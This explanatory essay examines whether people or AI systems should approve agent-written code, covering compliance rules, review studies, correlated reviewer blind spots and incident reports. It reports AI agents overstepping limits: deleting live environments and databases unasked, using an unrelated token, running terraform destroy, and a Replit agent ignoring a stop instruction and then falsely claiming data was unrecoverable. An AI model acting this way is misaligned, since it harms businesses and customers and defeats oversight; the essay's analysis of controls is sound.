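It can also be unclear who counts as the author. Like Shared Kiro Crew, Kiro's web agent opens pull requests under its own name by default, so the developer who requested the work can approve them. But Kiro also lists that developer as a co-author of every commit, so if the developer does approve, an auditor comparing the two records would see that the reviewer was also an author. Kiro has a setting that opens pull requests in the developer's name instead. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so with this setting, any review the team requires has to come from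 someone else. For a company under PCI DSS, the setting may matter more than much of the vendor's written advice.

SOC 2, a report that many business customers ask their software suppliers for, is less specific. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls against general criteria. The supplier describes how it approves changes, and the accountant judges whether that process is suitable and whether the supplier followed it. In principle, a supplier could describe a process in which an agent's approval is enough for low-risk changes.

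Whether auditors will accept that description is unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance software company Vanta, someone considering such a policy asked how others had handled it with their auditors and how to stop Vanta's test for pull request approvals from flagging every automated merge as a failure. In *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant*, Scalr takes the stricter view that a named person other than the author must still approve each change. Scalr has its own product to sell, and a company can't predict its auditor's decision from a forum question or a vendor's reading.

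### Checking that the settings work

A company that chooses its own controls also has to check whether they work, preferably with the "independent assurance" that Madelein van der Hout of Forrester recommended in Observer. In the same article, Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said many customers' designs lack a second model to check the first's output on important work. AWS's framework recommends using a different model for this check where practical, to avoid shared blind spots. But if the same provider supplies both models and the controls around them, the customer still lacks the independent assurance that van der Hout recommended.

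Customers can do some of the checking themselves. A team can use the agent's account to open a harmless pull request and try to merge it without approval, which should fail. An administrator who runs this test from their own account may learn nothing useful, because the default exemption for administrators could let the merge through.

Small mistakes in a settings file can also remove a control. If an administrator misspells a field name in a Kiro policy, Kiro rejects the whole file and blocks every tool call until someone fixes it. But if they misspell what they want to restrict, such as "shel" for "shell", Kiro shows a warning, skips that rule and applies the rest. Kiro therefore advises administrators to attempt a forbidden action after installing a policy. Such tests can show that a gate blocks an unapproved change, but not how many faults reviewers miss in the changes they approve.

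## Do human and automated reviewers catch the faults in agent-written code?

All four policies depend on how many faults human and AI reviewers each miss. Researchers have good figures on how much code people now have to review, and they have tested AI reviewers on collections of known faults. They know less about how many faults human reviewers miss. Most of these collections consist of faults that human reviewers had already either found or missed, so the human score is fixed before the test begins.

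### Twice the work for each reviewer

The most detailed evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

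Output per developer doubled in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

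The company coped mainly by having AI review more pull requests. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person commented during review fell from 39% to 21%, but people still commented on more pull requests than before because the total number had tripled. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

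Quality did not fall sharply. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

These results fit a company whose reviewers still catch the faults, but they also fit one whose reviewers have stopped looking. The revert rate depends on more than the reviewers:

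revert rate = *f* × (1 − *d*) × *n* × *u*,

where *f* is the share of changes with a fault, *d* the share of those faults that reviewers catch, *n* the share of the missed faults that someone notices during the study, and *u* the share of noticed faults that the team deals with by reverting.

A team's revert rate can stay the same while its reviewers catch fewer faults. Suppose a team merges about 1,000 changes, 50 of them written with a fault. Its reviewers catch 30 of the faults, so 20 reach users. People notice 15 of those and revert ten, a revert rate of about 1%. If the reviewers had caught only ten, 40 would have reached users. People might then have noticed 20, reverted ten and repaired the other ten with new changes. The revert rate would still be about 1%, but twice as many faults would have reached users. A decline in review could also be hidden if agents wrote fewer faults. If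 only 30 changes had a fault and reviewers caught ten of them, 20 would still reach users, although the reviewers had caught a third of the faults instead of three-fifths.

The merge rate is even less informative, because it stays high when a reviewer approves everything. He and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. Reverts per developer did rise 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show a similar pattern.

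One comparison suggests that people who did review were paying attention. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments after June 2025 and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, so it is unclear whether reviewers found more faults. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

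Much of the extra code that agents produce doesn't reach users as new software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools, and compared matched developers before and after adoption. The cumulative effect of the tools, up to and including autonomous agents, was to increase commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

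Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. In the formula that economists commonly use for this, with equal weights assumed here for simplicity, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

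where *A* is the AI's effort and *H* is people's. If *A* rises to 2.8 times its old level and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited supply of AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

Review is an obvious possible bottleneck, but so are deciding what to build and finding out whether customers want it. The study also counts releases rather than faults, so it can't show whether people held back bad code or delayed good code.

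Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the review queue by much. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This could hide a real benefit, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try an AI reviewer. Survey respondents preferred other remedies, such as more time and staff for review, more checking by authors before they open a pull request, and directing reviewers to the concerns that matter most.

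### What people say they check

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* is based on a survey of more than 1,100 developers at companies. According to Sonar, 96% of them "do not fully trust that AI-generated code is functionally correct", but only 48% "always check their AI-assisted code before committing it". In the same survey, 38% said reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

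The gap between the 96% of developers who don't fully trust AI code and the 48% who always check it before committing is less alarming than it looks. Someone who trusts the code nineteen times out of twenty still counts among the 96%, while someone who skips only spelling corrections is left out of the 48%. Developers also commit code before opening a pull request, so a colleague may still review what they didn't. The developers reported their own habits, and Sonar sells a code-checking product, SonarQube, that its report calls "the essential verification layer for AI code". Still, if a developer commits agent-written code unread and then merges it under a rule that lets authors approve their own changes, no human may have checked it.

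Studies of GitHub records differ widely on how often people review AI-written code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no traceable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

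Much of the disagreement probably comes from which projects the researchers chose and how they counted. If nine projects each merge ten reviewed pull requests and a tenth project merges 910 without review, then 91% of pull requests have no review, although nine of the ten projects review everything. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) avoided this by calculating a rate for each project first. In the median project, almost no pull requests merged without review, whether people or agents had written them. *Comprehension Audits* likewise found that the gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared after weighting by contributor. So a small number of very active contributors may account for much of the unreviewed code.

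Developers on projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones by risk, apparently without a written policy. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 69% of agents' changes to tests in these projects merged without review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. A quarter of bug fixes is still a lot to leave unreviewed, because they change how the program behaves.

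A recorded review doesn't prove that anyone read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traceable AI. This suggests people are paying less attention, although they may also comment less because an AI reviewer has already made the same points.

### Why rejections and merges say little about faults

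People reject many agent-written changes, but often for reasons other than a fault that a reviewer found. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which people rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. In research summarised by *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejected agent pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the build or tests failed. An automated check would have caught the build and test failures without a person.

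In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of merging, for people and agents alike. Merging a change because a trusted colleague sent it may be reasonable, but it doesn't test the change.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which the decision to merge was a poor guide to the code's later quality. It also cites evidence that people merged most pull requests from Claude Code but revised nearly half of those first. A count of merges leaves out these revisions, some of which must have removed faults.

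Agents also differ in how often they seem to write passwords or keys directly into code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) analyzed pull requests on GitHub and flagged this possible fault in 0.9% of agents' pull requests overall, 3.3% of Claude Code's and 2.2% of people's. A company using Claude Code would underestimate how often its reviewers needed to look for this fault if it relied on the average for all agents.

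### AI reviewers on known faults

To measure detection directly, researchers need code changes with known faults. They report recall, the share of known faults that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that identify a known fault. A comment about a real problem that isn't on the researchers' list lowers precision, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean many false alarms.

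In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced real bugs in large open-source projects back to the pull requests that had introduced the faulty lines. They used a language model to discard bugs that a reviewer could not reasonably have spotted, and checked 174 of the remaining cases by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reviewed each of those pull requests once and found 27% of the bugs. Only 3.6% of its comments identified the known bug, but another model, acting as the judge, rated 84% of them useful in some way and the other 16% wrong, irrelevant or trivial.

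When the researchers had GPT-5.2 look again for bugs it had missed, it found 33% of the bugs, and the share of useless comments rose to 34%. Based on their percentages, this second approach found ten more bugs and produced about 160 more useless comments, about 16 for each additional bug. A team might accept that many useless comments on login code but probably not on help pages.

Every bug in this test had already got past whatever review its project gave it, so human reviewers score zero by design. Comparing that score with 27% would be unfair to them because the test leaves out every fault they caught.

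*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) has the opposite bias, towards human reviewers. The researchers took 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests and wrote an automated test for each, so human reviewers score 100% by design. An AI reviewer commented on the original change, a coding agent revised the code using those comments, and the test checked whether the problem was gone. Claude Code did best of the four AI tools, with 32.1% of the problems fixed, and all four together dealt with 41.5%.

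Two researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful, though the comments came from only six pull requests. The tools mostly found different problems from the ones human reviewers had raised, which supports using both. Many of the 234 problems also weren't faults that users would notice, because 82% of the tests inspected the code's structure without running it.

The most recent comparison, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), tested AI reviewers on both bugs that people had caught before the merge and bugs found only afterwards. It counted a bug as found if it was among the reviewer's top five findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those found after the merge, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 47.7%. The GPT-5.2 results in *CR-Bench* therefore probably understate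 what currently available AI reviewers can catch.

This test also fixes people's score at 50%, by giving half the weight to bugs they caught and half to bugs they missed, so it can't show that an AI reviewer now finds about 50% more faults than a person does. It does allow a rough estimate for joint review. If people still caught every bug they had caught before, and Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs they missed, together they would find about 82%, roughly ten percentage points more than the AI reviewer found alone.

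That estimate assumes people would review code just as carefully with an AI report in front of them, which is the point in doubt. It also counts every bug equally. The extra ten points could justify a lot of reviewing if they included failures that stop customers paying, but if they were mostly cosmetic bugs, few companies would wait for the reviews.

AI reviewers do worse when they have to search a whole program instead of a single change. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 audited five repositories with 755 known bugs and found 21.2% of them. The audit cost $353 and produced 1,707 findings, 10% of which matched a known bug. The other findings may include real faults that the maintainers haven't fixed, but someone has to check them to find out. A review limited to one pull request gives the model far less to search, which probably explains much of the difference between 21.2% and 71.9%.

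### From finding faults to approving changes

A review agent can be useful if one of its five suggestions identifies the right fault, but an approval agent has to accept or refuse the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches for Django, a widely used web framework. The models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, and Opus 5.5 did as well at medium effort as at high. Customers who choose the quickest review to save money may therefore let more faults through.

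Django's code is public, and Opus 5.5 could fully recall the official fix for some of the problems. It accepted wrong patches for those problems more often than for the others. The researchers call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that a good score on familiar public code doesn't come simply from having seen the fix.

Developers seem to filter suggestions from AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower share than they adopted from people. They may have improved the result by rejecting bad suggestions, or they may have rejected good ones too.

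*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which trained critic models caught more bugs than people working without help. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. The study is relevant here because the critics reviewed code written by models, but it compared critiques and did not follow approved changes into production. Both coding agents and reviewers have also improved considerably since then.

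### When the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason that the coding agent made it. If both run on the same model, they were trained on the same examples and may make the same mistake about how a library behaves. Both may also be given the same incomplete description of the task, in which case even a reviewer running on another company's model would lack the information needed to catch the fault.

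How much a second review helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, 16% of faults get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same faults, 40% get through, the same as with one reviewer. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 28% get through (0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6). A company that treats two AI approvals as independent could therefore be letting through nearly twice as many faults as it thinks.

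In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write programs for the same 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
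|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own faulty programs, so it could catch many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired five more of them, which could mean that a different model catches different faults or that Claude was the better programmer. The two reviewers performed the same on Claude's ten faulty programs. The largest effect was that GPT-5.5 broke 13 programs that Claude had written correctly. A review agent that only comments would do less damage. Contest problems also come with complete instructions, unlike most pull requests.

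In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The work was a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of the two reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7%.

The second model may have helped because it differed from the first or because it was good at reviewing. Song found no significant difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. A weaker outside model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Two reviews by the same model did overlap more, sharing 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The study is a preprint by one author, who excluded some sessions because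 their records were unreliable.

Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for code review, the faults that reviewers miss could overlap more as models improve, even while each reviewer misses fewer.

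Models can sometimes recognise security flaws in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 samples of AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable to attack, and asked each model to review the samples it had written. The models recognised the problem in 70 of them (78.7%). But the researchers told the models to look for security flaws, and every sample had one, so a reviewer that always reported a flaw would have scored 100%.

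Faults are harder to catch when recognizing them requires business knowledge that the reviewer lacks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test with five functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. One of them used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. An AI reviewer examined it five times, flagged the order of the data each time and declared the method correct. The code was tidy and did what it appeared to do, so it contained no clue to the mistake. Detection rates across a panel of four models from three families still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

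The online shop's payment timeout is a fault of this kind, and a second model would have no more information about the slow bank than the first. Most of the tests above don't measure how much such knowledge helps a reviewer.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A large company could compare approval policies by randomly assigning agent-written changes to be approved by a person, an AI system, or both. Random assignment matters because teams normally send the riskiest changes to people, which makes human approval look worse than it is. All the changes would go through the same tests and staged rollout.

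Some of the changes would contain planted faults, so the company would know how many each group had missed. A rule on the server would stop these changes from reaching customers after approval. The planted faults should include mistaken assumptions about the business as well as ordinary programming errors, or the experiment would favour reviewers who know only the code.

To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the company would need about 385 planted faults in each group. The planted faults should be rare, because reviewers who met them too often would start looking harder than usual. If one change in fifty contained a planted fault, each group would need about 19,000 changes.

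The other changes would go to production as usual. For perhaps three months after that, investigators would trace every production fault to the change that caused it, without knowing who or what had approved that change. They would count a fault whether the team reverted the change, switched it off or repaired it. If 3% of the changes approved by humans alone caused a production fault, compared with 2% of those approved jointly, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group to detect the difference.

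That figure assumes that changes are independent, but changes by the same developer tend to resemble one another. With 40 changes per developer and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company would need nearly three times as many changes, or about 11,300 in each group. Ignoring this correlation can make an effect appear where there is none. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) retracted its own result on planted defects after correcting for this kind of correlation.

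The 19,000 changes per group would be enough for both counts, or about 57,000 in total. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have collected that many in a little over eight months. A company the size of Anthropic could collect them in days, but it would still have to wait for the production faults to appear.

The human reviewers would need a normal workload, since their attention may depend on it. The company could also vary that workload at random. In the joint group, half the reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI system's verdict, which would show how often the verdict changed their minds and whether the changes were for the better. The company should also compare two passes by the same model with one pass by each of two models. Otherwise it might credit a second vendor's model with finding faults that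 a second pass by the first model would have found.

Besides faults, the company would record reviewers' time, delays and the number of good changes each group rejected. It should also decide beforehand to analyse different kinds of change separately. Human approval might make no difference on help pages but prevent serious failures in payment code, so an average over both could lead the company to the wrong policy for each.

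## Would an approval gate have prevented the known failures?

Without such an experiment, the main evidence on what approval prevents comes from past failures. In most of the cases below, the agent ran a command directly on a live system without opening a pull request, so a rule about who may merge code would have made no difference. A second person's approval of the command, narrower permissions or a quick way to undo the damage might have helped.

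### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. In mid-December 2025 it went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and there are two accounts of why.

Four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

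Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a command typed by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that the outage affected no other service and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

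TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The first account therefore depends on anonymous employees and the second on the company that sells Kiro.

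In both accounts, though, someone had enough access to take down a live service. Whoever was to blame, Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had not included the right to delete it. Matt Garman's later rule that an agent should have at most its operator's permissions would not have been enough, because the operator's own permissions were too broad.

If the Financial Times' sources are right, merge review would not have helped, because an agent can delete a running environment without changing any branch.

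A second person would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion of the live service. They would only have had to recognise what the command did and which system it would affect, whereas objecting to the online shop's payment timeout took special knowledge.

Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro's default permission prompts were on. If they were, the engineer presumably approved the deletion, and the outage is evidence that a single person's approval can fail. If they were off, nobody approved it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step.

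Afterwards AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. "Production access" is also ambiguous. The rule might require a colleague to approve each change to a live system, including any deletion. Or it might only require a colleague to approve an engineer's access, after which the engineer and the agent could act alone. The second version would have helped in December only if the colleague had noticed that the role was too broad.

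The Decoder argued that adding these safeguards only after the outage casts doubt on Amazon's claim that user error was the only cause. But an overly broad role and a missing peer review are both failures in how people control access, so the new rule is also consistent with Amazon's explanation. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review whether or not AI is involved.

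The companies also disagree about a second incident. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon has published too little about the event for anyone to judge which control would have prevented it.

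### Databases that agents could delete

In July 2025, before the AWS incident, an agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, but nothing enforced the instruction. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building or testing an application would no longer work on live data. TechTarget mentioned Lemkin's case in its report on the Kiro outage.

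A similar deletion in February 2026 is better documented because the person responsible, Alexey Grigorev, described it himself. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains how Claude Code deleted the whole course platform while helping him move a different website to AWS.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. It relies on a "state file" that lists what it has already created. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform on his new computer had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed an implausibly long list of new resources and stopped Terraform. He then asked Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those.

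Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

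An ordinary approval prompt might well have failed here. Grigorev had read what the agent was about to do and found it reasonable, so he would probably have clicked yes if asked whether to run `terraform destroy`. He lacked a list of what the command would delete. Terraform can produce one, and he had noticed the first mistake an hour earlier because he saw a long list of resources. But his timeline describes the destructive command as an "auto-approve" one, an option that skips Terraform's usual confirmation prompt.

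Separate permissions would have been more dependable. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website apart from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had kept them apart, the clean-up would probably not have reached the course database. He has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He points out that anyone with enough access can still switch it off from the command line, so it protects better against accidents than against an agent trying to get around an obstacle.

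Recovery took 24 hours. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a backup he couldn't see in his own account. One table held 1,943,200 rows. A program now restores the latest backup every night, checks that a query runs on the restored database and keeps the copy. If the same thing happened again, he could switch to a copy at most about a day old.

Grigorev also added a strict approval gate. His agents may no longer run Terraform commands or write files. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He blames himself for the loss, which makes his account more believable than most, since he has no vendor to defend or legal claim to press.

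### A token left in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a login failed because the credentials didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

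It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses at its hosting company, Railway. The token also allowed its holder to delete storage, which Crane says he didn't know. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the volume and the backups stored on it in nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

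Merge review could not have stopped this, because the agent was not proposing a code change. Requiring approval before each command might have. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so an attentive developer would have had good reason to refuse. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. A developer who assumed, as the agent did, that it belonged to staging could have approved the deletion.

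The agent had instructions against destructive actions. Crane published what he calls its written confession, in which it lists the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible but false explanation afterwards. It is better evidence that written rules were in place and didn't work, because Crane says the text matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

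Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but admitted that this choice wasn't obvious when they created a token. PocketOS's token had the widest access possible.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's staging environment would have protected the production database. But if the company needed the token to manage web addresses in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the database. In 2025, after malicious instructions ended up in its Amazon Q extension for a code editor, AWS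 blamed an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, according to TechTarget.

Being able to undo the deletion quickly would have helped PocketOS's customers most. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its API, which agents use, took effect immediately. Crane noticed and contacted Railway's management within ten minutes, so with the 48-hour delay he could have restored everything before the weekend. Instead he restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

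Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is the better idea, because an agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name, but it can't answer a text unless someone has given it access to a phone. Both measures would slow automated jobs that legitimately delete storage, which may be why Railway chose to delay deletion instead.

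### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one that lasted about six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon said at the time that a software deployment had caused that outage.

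Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a meeting on 10 March about the outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion was meant to hide the cause or to correct a mistake.

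Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error affect more than it should have.

If that is right, a human in the loop didn't prevent the failure. The agent didn't need production access, because an engineer read its advice and acted on it. A second engineer might have known the wiki was out of date, or might have checked the same page and agreed. Amazon hasn't said what the engineer did, so it's unclear whether the action passed through a merge or whether anyone could have undone it quickly. Amazon's own explanation points to the most promising remedy, which is to limit how much of the site a single mistake can affect.

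The incident also shows a difficulty with rules that apply only to AI-assisted work. If an engineer reads an agent's advice and types the command, the record shows an ordinary human action. A rule requiring extra approval for AI-assisted changes would apply only if the engineer disclosed the agent's advice.

Accounts differ on whether Amazon introduced such a rule. The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and Wharton's newsletter on accountable AI reported that Amazon had done this. But Amazon told Rogelberg that it doesn't require senior engineers to approve these changes, and its public statement denied any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

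Press reports based on internal documents do describe tighter controls. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. One possible way to reconcile the reports is that this rule covers every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon could then have adopted the rule and still truthfully deny having a special requirement for AI.

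### A change that people reviewed and voted for

In February 2026, people approved a harmful change at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, after both an AI system and a person had reviewed it. Borrowers on Moonwell deposit one kind of token as security for a loan in another. If the security's value falls too low, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the security in return. This is called liquidation. The software gets token prices from a feed called an oracle.

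The change misconfigured the oracle, so Moonwell's software valued a token called cbETH at $1.12 when its market price was about $2,200, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Loans backed by cbETH then appeared to have almost no security. Traders and automated programs liquidated 1,096 of the tokens, worth about $2.4 million at the market price, and left the platform with $1.78 million in bad debt.

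The pull request went through more checks than most code gets, and the fault got past all of them. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, a person reviewed the change, and the platform's members approved it with 99.1% of the vote. Many of the voters may have relied on the earlier reviews instead of reading the code, in which case the vote added little to the chance of catching the fault.

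The pull request named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but that doesn't prove Claude wrote the faulty line. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as a fix to how the code validated numbers and some error handling. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake. The case is therefore better evidence about human approval than about the quality of AI-written code.

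A simple automated test would have been more likely to catch the error than another reviewer. The software's price was wrong by a factor of nearly 2,000, so a test that compared it with the market price would have failed. Moonwell also had reason to want such a test, because it had lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 when it mispriced a different asset. Narrower permissions for the agent would not have helped, because people put the change into effect.

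The approval process then delayed the repair. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days. Nobody could bypass them, and liquidations continued in the meantime. Moonwell would have lost less if it had required a vote to change the oracle but let a small group switch it off immediately.

### What six failures can't show

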